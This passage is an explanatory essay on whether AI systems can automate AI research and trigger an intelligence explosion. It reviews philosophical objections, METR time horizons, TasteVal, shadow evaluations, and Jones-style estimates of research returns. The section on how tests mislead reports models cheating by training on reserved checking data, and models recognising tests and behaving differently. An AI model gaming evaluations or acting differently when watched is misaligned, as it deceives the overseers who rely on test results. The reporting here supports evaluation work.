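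Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies that would be. The chips that OpenAI alone has for running models can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Since the number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

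The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which is far from guaranteed. It also uses all of the computing power that OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. But even one percent of the central figure is 200,000 researchers, so the workforce would still be far larger than today's if the estimate were much too high.

The AI workforce would also keep growing on the same chips. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to a little over two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so reaching that increase through software alone would take longer. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades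 to grow a hundredfold.

The size of such a workforce is much clearer than how much extra research it would do. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in order. Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one. Their best intuitive argument is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth of their present researchers, or if those researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. This makes it plausible that research labour limits progress now, but it doesn't follow that going from 999 to 1,000 times today's workforce would add as much as doubling it.

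The paper's 22 authors include three Turing Award winners (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and economists, philosophers and policy researchers. The list shows that interest in the idea extends well beyond futurists, but it isn't a survey of the field. Some of the authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, and others have studied or warned about an intelligence explosion for years.

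Their conclusion is more cautious than the headlines were. They find a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set one off, but are probably getting close. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later in the article accurately reported that the authors consider one far from certain.

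### How long the growth has to last

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as requiring growth to accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth rarely accelerates for so long. The world's population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Predictions of sustained acceleration therefore need very strong evidence, and Thorstad considers the hypothesis unlikely until someone provides it.

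The main reason to expect a slowdown is that research gets harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Using AIs as researchers wouldn't help with this, in Thorstad's view, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

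Chan and colleagues accept that diminishing returns will push against acceleration. But progress depends on the amount of research effort as well as its productivity. In the case of Moore's law, each unit of research effort achieved less and less, yet chips kept improving exponentially for decades because companies kept adding researchers. Companies can't expand a human workforce indefinitely, but an AI workforce grows with each improvement it makes. Progress can therefore accelerate if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in productivity. The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, with wide uncertainty.

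They also make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. The intelligence explosion they describe lasts only while r stays above 1, and they agree that r can't stay above 1 forever. If AI progress became ten times faster for two years and then slowed down, Thorstad's singularity hypothesis might still be false, but most people in the 2026 debate would say that an intelligence explosion had happened. Thorstad is right that a bold claim needs strong evidence, but this weaker claim needs less evidence.

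Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts, and invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that grew exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first in METR's measurements, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But companies were rapidly adding chips and researchers over the same period, so we can't tell from this growth what software improvements alone would achieve.

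### Human level and the limits above it

Walsh questions why anything special should happen when machines reach human-level intelligence. Human intelligence is one region of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and Copernicus and Darwin taught us to be suspicious of theories that give us a special place. It is also unclear whether a machine would have to overtake average humans or the cleverest who ever lived. A defender might answer that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes that our designs would be good enough to start an intelligence explosion, which is what the defender has to prove.

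This seems right as an objection to a tipping point in intelligence itself, but the workforce argument uses the human level simply because humans currently do the research. Once a machine can do a researcher's job at an affordable cost, a company can add researchers by running more copies. This threshold isn't arbitrary, though it may be blurred because machines take over some tasks years before others. Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point. Chalmers says it could in principle lie below the human level, if a system that was less intelligent overall were good enough at designing its successors. If the human level isn't special, an explosion could start earlier or later than people expect, or not at all.

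Walsh also worries that intelligence may have limits, which may not be far above the human level. Some would come from physics, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, such as the limit on how many stable relationships people can maintain, usually put at between 100 and 250. Hutter gives a simple example: tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, which no amount of extra intelligence can beat. The real world is far more complex, but Hutter describes a formal measure of intelligence that has a maximum even there. A theoretical agent called AIXI reaches it, but no real computer could run AIXI. Hutter doubts that people are close to this maximum but can't rule it out.

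Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit just recently. There is now more direct evidence in mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so any ceiling there is above the level people had reached unaided. For a software-driven explosion, the limit that matters is how much ability the best possible algorithm could get out of a given number of chips. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but the further away it is, the larger an explosion could be before growth stopped.

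### Minds, surroundings and speed

François Chollet, who later devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote, and he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. On this view, a superhuman brain in today's world would achieve little more than a clever person does. He also argued that civilization as a whole designs AI, and that it has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without an explosion.

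The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The institute responded that most of those problems have no pattern, while the real world has many, and that people reached the Moon with brains that did not evolve for spaceflight. On Chollet's point about upbringing, it argued that an AI may need some experience, but not much. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, started with no human games and surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. However, Go has fixed rules and a program can determine who won, so the example applies best to work that a program can check.

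MIRI also asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. It guesses that progress might become fifty times faster. The guess isn't based on data, but it makes the disagreement with Chollet precise. He had written that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies that faster thinking would make almost no difference.

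The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history, but argued that a simulated population of average people would still speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. This is close to the workforce argument of 2026, and it largely avoids Chollet's objection because it relies on adding researchers rather than making a single mind more intelligent.

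Chollet thought that a bigger community wouldn't help much either, since science had advanced at a steady pace despite its growing resources. He judged that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. Boaz thought that science had been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. MIRI broadly agreed with Chollet about recent history but blamed the steady pace on badly run human institutions. Nobody in this exchange measured scientific progress, so it settles little. MIRI also gives the example of a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. MIRI attributes his win to the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid, but the game is still a reason not to assume that a million researchers do a million times as much research as one.

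A narrower form of Chollet's point still holds. Researchers need something to act on and learn from, and for AI research this is mostly a data center, where they run code and train models. AI systems can work there without a body or a childhood, but they can't get more chips by thinking alone.

Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence supports the same conclusion. If a mind and its surroundings both speed up by the same factor, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it gets no more observations in a day. A sped-up researcher, for example, would still have to wait for the same experiments. Walsh makes a related point with an example adapted from Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster still doesn't play chess.

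As the dog example shows, speed matters little until a system can do the job at all. Once it can, a machine that does an expert's work a hundred times faster gets more done in the same time, whether or not it counts as more intelligent. Chalmers therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a pure speed explosion, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. If the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Besides the laws of physics, the obvious weak point is that chip factories are slow to build, which is why the current argument relies on software.

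Hutter also considers an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. This contradicts the idea of a software-driven explosion, but it is a judgement about a simulated society, and Hutter doesn't estimate how much better the algorithms could get. He also accepts that a larger society may produce more inventions in the same time, and the number of inventions per year is what matters for forecasting AI progress.

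### What follows from AGI alone

AGI would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Even if improvements stayed easy to find and chips were plentiful, the first AGI could cost more than a researcher's salary to run, so a company could afford few copies. People could also decide not to build more capable systems, and Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, in people or in the machines, was a more likely obstacle than any limit on intelligence. Good's conclusion follows only with an added premise about how much each generation contributes to the next, and that premise has to be tested by measurement.

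An intelligence explosion could also begin before AGI, and lead to it, if AI research is automated first. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have the data and a strong incentive to automate it.

Whether a rapid take-off follows therefore depends on quantities that the philosophical argument doesn't specify. One is the share of AI research that AI systems can do. The others are the number and quality of the AI researchers that a company's chips can run, the returns to research effort, the value of extra research labour when chips and data don't grow with it, and the time between one AI system and the better one it helps build.

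## How to test whether AI systems can do AI research

An AI research project starts with a question, such as whether a model would learn as much from half the training data. A researcher then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, finds out why it crashes or gives nonsense, interprets the results, and writes them up. In most tests, the AI system does only some of these steps, and people or another program do the rest. Forecasters therefore need to know which steps the AI did before they draw conclusions from its score.

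### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR and mainly concern writing, running and debugging code. METR gives AI systems software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human expert needs. It uses the results to find each system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate. AI systems are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

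METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

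The 50 percent time horizon is h, because the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The number b describes how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which would be a quarter of h if b were 1.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares the model with a new hire rather than with someone who already knows the project.

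Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes when Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with other METR researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, nearly 50 times the earlier figure, and the horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about 3.6.

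The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two professionals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

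Doubling the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this easy range, so the easy range doesn't explain the growth in time horizons since then.

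METR finds capability harder to measure as models improve because it runs out of tasks that they fail. If a model completes nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest tasks, where little data constrains it. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its task set at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Longer tasks help, but timing a person on a month-long task takes a month of a professional's work, and METR already has to guess how long people would need for many of its long tasks.

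A long time horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can find a particular bug. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced human researchers hours or days. This is compatible with METR's figures, since a model can still fail many tasks shorter than its 50 percent horizon. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while a fault in a company's own research code may make sense only to someone who knows the code's history.

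### Tasks with and without a quick check

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check, but they aren't the easiest kind for AI. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the 50 percent horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The author had expected it to be four times longer. In the author's own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects.

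As in mathematics, it helps when results are easy to check, both in training and while the model works. Redwood's author suspects that checking matters more while the model works, because performance drops most sharply between tasks the AI can check for itself and tasks only its developers can check. If a model can write its own tests, bad decisions waste time but rarely ruin the result.

Some AI research tasks are cheap to check, such as writing a faster version of a precisely described experiment, building internal tools, or testing prompts on a cheap benchmark. Changes to a full-scale training run are not. Even a cheap check isn't enough if the task needs ideas. On a hard but easily checked AI research problem, Redwood's agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas to investigate.

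METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong tried six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

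Estimates differ on how much shorter horizons are on real research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The earlier Redwood estimate was only two or three times, for randomly chosen tasks at AI companies. Naam's ratios use better company data, but the METR-style horizons were extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal horizon without showing a weakness in the AI. By both estimates, benchmark horizons are too long for everyday research, so anyone who uses them in a forecast has to decide how far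 to shorten them.

### TasteVal

Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this separately from coding by dividing the work between two AI systems. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It can use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The eight tasks cover problems such as selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each ends with a numerical score on test data that the Researcher never sees.

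Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same chip, time limits and coding model, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

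Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results vary widely between tasks. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The same runs show no such acceleration if we compare only final scores and ignore chip time. By that measure, the models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has grown at the same pace as before.

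The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a new component. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this result doesn't show that the models were less inventive. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent followed or tuned an existing recipe, and 8 percent changed a known method. Invention may not be necessary or worthwhile in a project limited to forty hours on one chip.

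Clear scores make the tasks easier than much real research. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the rule behind it, so the models had to devise their own way of measuring progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version, so nobody knows how much their performance would have fallen.

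### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents nearly a whole project. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The agent investigates the question and writes its own paper. The original authors, who have already spent months on the problem, grade the result as they would a conference submission.

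Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles the data the model was meant for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce each of its papers, with $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for chips. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave its papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

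The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the program that ran the agents. This surprised the research team. Of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

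The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. They tested them on small, artificial or handpicked datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again from a different idea. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several signals for detecting changed data, found none that worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

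Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own favored answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they published the reviews, along with the agent's logs for one of the papers. They also repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

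### Ideas and peer review

Neither TasteVal nor the shadow evaluations let the AI choose the research question. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this step by giving AI agents a body of existing papers, asking them for research proposals, and comparing these with what researchers published next in the same area. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities, and using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. The agents were better at finding the general directions that people went on to pursue than at turning these into concrete approaches. Agents in the shadow evaluations failed at roughly the same point.

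The comparison measures agreement with human researchers rather than the quality of the ideas, so it would count a brilliant proposal as a miss if nobody else had thought of it, and would credit a popular one that led nowhere. AI systems may also be better at judging ideas than at producing them. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

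A few systems have gone through all the steps of research and submitted a paper to anonymous reviewers. The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, wrote three papers for a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports that the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

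These papers show that AI-written research can pass peer review, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. A company can generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. In two experiments, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

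### Why TasteVal and the shadow evaluations seem to disagree

TasteVal puts AI ahead of the best experts, while the shadow evaluations put it well below the standard of a good conference. Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Opus 4.8, which failed both shadow evaluations, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the expert standard and far below Opus 5.5. A newer model might do better in a shadow evaluation too. But the choice of model can't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 was close to expert level on TasteVal and a strong rejection is well below that level.

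The tests also leave different steps to the AI and measure its work against different standards:

| Test | Steps the AI carries out | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mainly coding, running, debugging | Time that professionals need |
| OpenAI's debugging tasks | Debugging | Researchers who complete them in hours or days |
| TasteVal | Designing experiments, interpreting results | Best expert attempt with the same chip time |
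| *IdeaTaste* | Choosing a question and an approach | Papers that people published next |
| Shadow evaluations | Everything after the question | A leading conference, as judged by the original authors |
| Peer review of AI papers | All steps, sometimes with human help | The acceptance threshold |

In TasteVal, a bad idea soon produces a bad score, and the Researcher can try something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and whether they had found it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell when it had no score to follow, which suggests that this difference matters, though four tasks are too few to show how much.

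The human baselines also differ. TasteVal's experts worked under the same limits as the models, but the papers in the shadow evaluations had taken their human authors months. A capable researcher with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection, and nobody tested this. Still, the graders objected mainly to how the agents chose and interpreted experiments. More time wouldn't necessarily have improved that, especially since the agents left much of their budget unused.

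How much each result matters for the feedback loop depends on what kind of research drives AI progress. Redwood's author believes a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that fast engineers with mediocre taste could do. If so, an AI that is good at raising a known score could speed up the work considerably while people supply the questions. If progress depends more on abandoning a failing approach and thinking of a better one, the two rejections are the more important evidence. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

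### How the tests can mislead

Some faults make AI systems look better at research than they are and others make them look worse. Each tends to show in a different place:

- A model can cheat, for example by training on data reserved for checking its work, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions in TasteVal. The score alone may look like honest progress, so testers have to read the records of what the model did. An AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models in TasteVal, but it could have missed some.
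- When a test is nearly saturated, confidence intervals widen and models of different ability get similar results. TasteVal's multiplier has a related weakness, since a model gets no extra credit for how far it exceeds the best expert's score.
- A narrow choice of tasks shows when the same model does much worse on other work or under a different kind of grading. METR found a substantial drop when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program check it. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.
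- Models may have seen the answers in training. A sudden advantage for models trained after the answers became public would be a warning sign. In *IdeaTaste* the opposite happened, and models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later ones.
- A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) from tests of capability, often because something in the environment looks fake. The sign to look for is a change in behavior when the same task looks more realistic.
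- Poor software around a model can hide what it is able to do. If so, results should improve with better software. In the shadow evaluations, a bug forced 14 restarts in one project and five in the other, and the agents lost some of their working memory each time. Yet both papers had the same kinds of faults, and so did the one that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with different software.

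## How to calculate whether the feedback would accelerate or fade

No test has shown that AI systems can do all of AI research. But suppose they could, and a company gave them the whole job. Most calculations about an intelligence explosion start from an equation economists use to compare the growth in AI labour with the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy. For AI research it becomes

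dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The number β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond that nobody restocks. If β is 0.4, a given team's yearly percentage gain shrinks by 24 percent each time efficiency doubles.

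With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down for any β above zero. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), one substitution removes this obstacle. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them:

L = C × A

A company that doubles its software's efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L, and dividing both sides by A to get a percentage growth rate, gives

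growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the number of chips stays the same, only the last term changes. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, so progress fades. When they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If research labour grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, one doubling of research effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency, and therefore of the AI workforce, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of research effort. If r is 0.75, it brings only three quarters of a doubling, and each later round brings a smaller increase.

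Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A after the substitution, while most of the other papers use it for λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 under the first definition and 1.5 under the second. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the choice of definition changes the size of r but not whether the feedback accelerates or fades. From here on, r means λ/β.

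### An example with a fixed number of chips

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes less than two. The first ten, which together raise efficiency about a thousandfold, take just under three years, compared with five years at the original pace. If the pattern continued without limit, the total time would converge to about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, or 46 months, and efficiency would be infinite at that point. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Ord expects the equation to stop describing reality before then.

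If β rises to 0.8 and everything else stays the same, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so progress fades but never stops. The tenth doubling takes 21 months, and all ten take about ten years.

A value of r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration on a fixed number of chips, but automating research could still make a large difference. If the same company instead had a fixed team of human researchers, with the same β of 0.8 and the same first doubling time, ten doublings would take about 172 years.

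Even in the example's accelerating case, efficiency has to improve a lot before the pace changes much. Progress is only four times as fast after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and ten times as fast after a 100,000-fold gain. Nobody knows whether software has that much room for improvement.

### Estimates of r

To measure r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For efficiency, they used existing estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. For instance, a language model from 2025 might need about a third as much training computation as one from 2024 to match its performance. For research effort, they counted the papers published in each subfield.

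The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the estimate for language models is 1.89, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Other estimates are similarly spread out. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that full automation could set off an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published figures and gives Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4. It also includes Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate for computer vision, which is 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The lowest central figure, 0.83, comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege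 Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The chess data on results are unusually good because ratings record how strong programs were at each date, whereas for the other fields researchers have only an average growth rate. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, and r may well differ between fields.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and got a lower value than they did by counting papers. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computation gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, as they suggest, r is about 0.96. Counting papers gives almost twice that for language models, so the choice of what to count as research effort can determine whether r is above or below the threshold.

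Both ways of counting miss some of the work that improved language models. A count of papers on language misses the research on residual connections, a technique that language models use but that was first developed for computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas the company used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r.

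An error in the other direction, which would make the estimates of r too high, may be more serious. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which companies were also adding chips very quickly. Some software improvements only work well at large scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training computation but fairly small ones when there isn't. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to chips, and r would be lower in a period when the number of chips hardly grew. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning and better software around the model, and counting these could raise r.

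The efficiency that researchers have measured also differs from the efficiency in L = C × A. Existing estimates mostly concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call this assumption potentially questionable.

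Most of the central estimates are above 1, which gives some support to the near view but doesn't come close to establishing it. The feedback accelerates if the true value is above 1 and fades if it is below, and the gap between 0.8 and 1.9 is well within the errors expected from counting papers or employees.

### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate would be ten times as high as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

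The calculation assumes full automation, so the 17 months start only once AI does all the research. It also assumes that r stays constant while efficiency rises about 370-fold, and it leaves out limits on data and on chips for experiments.

The value of r alone doesn't determine the speed, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the growth rate depends on the difference between them. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, higher than the 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, yet acceleration is much slower because the difference is only 0.2 instead of 0.39. Ho and Whitfill also warn that their data can't determine the two exponents separately. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double.

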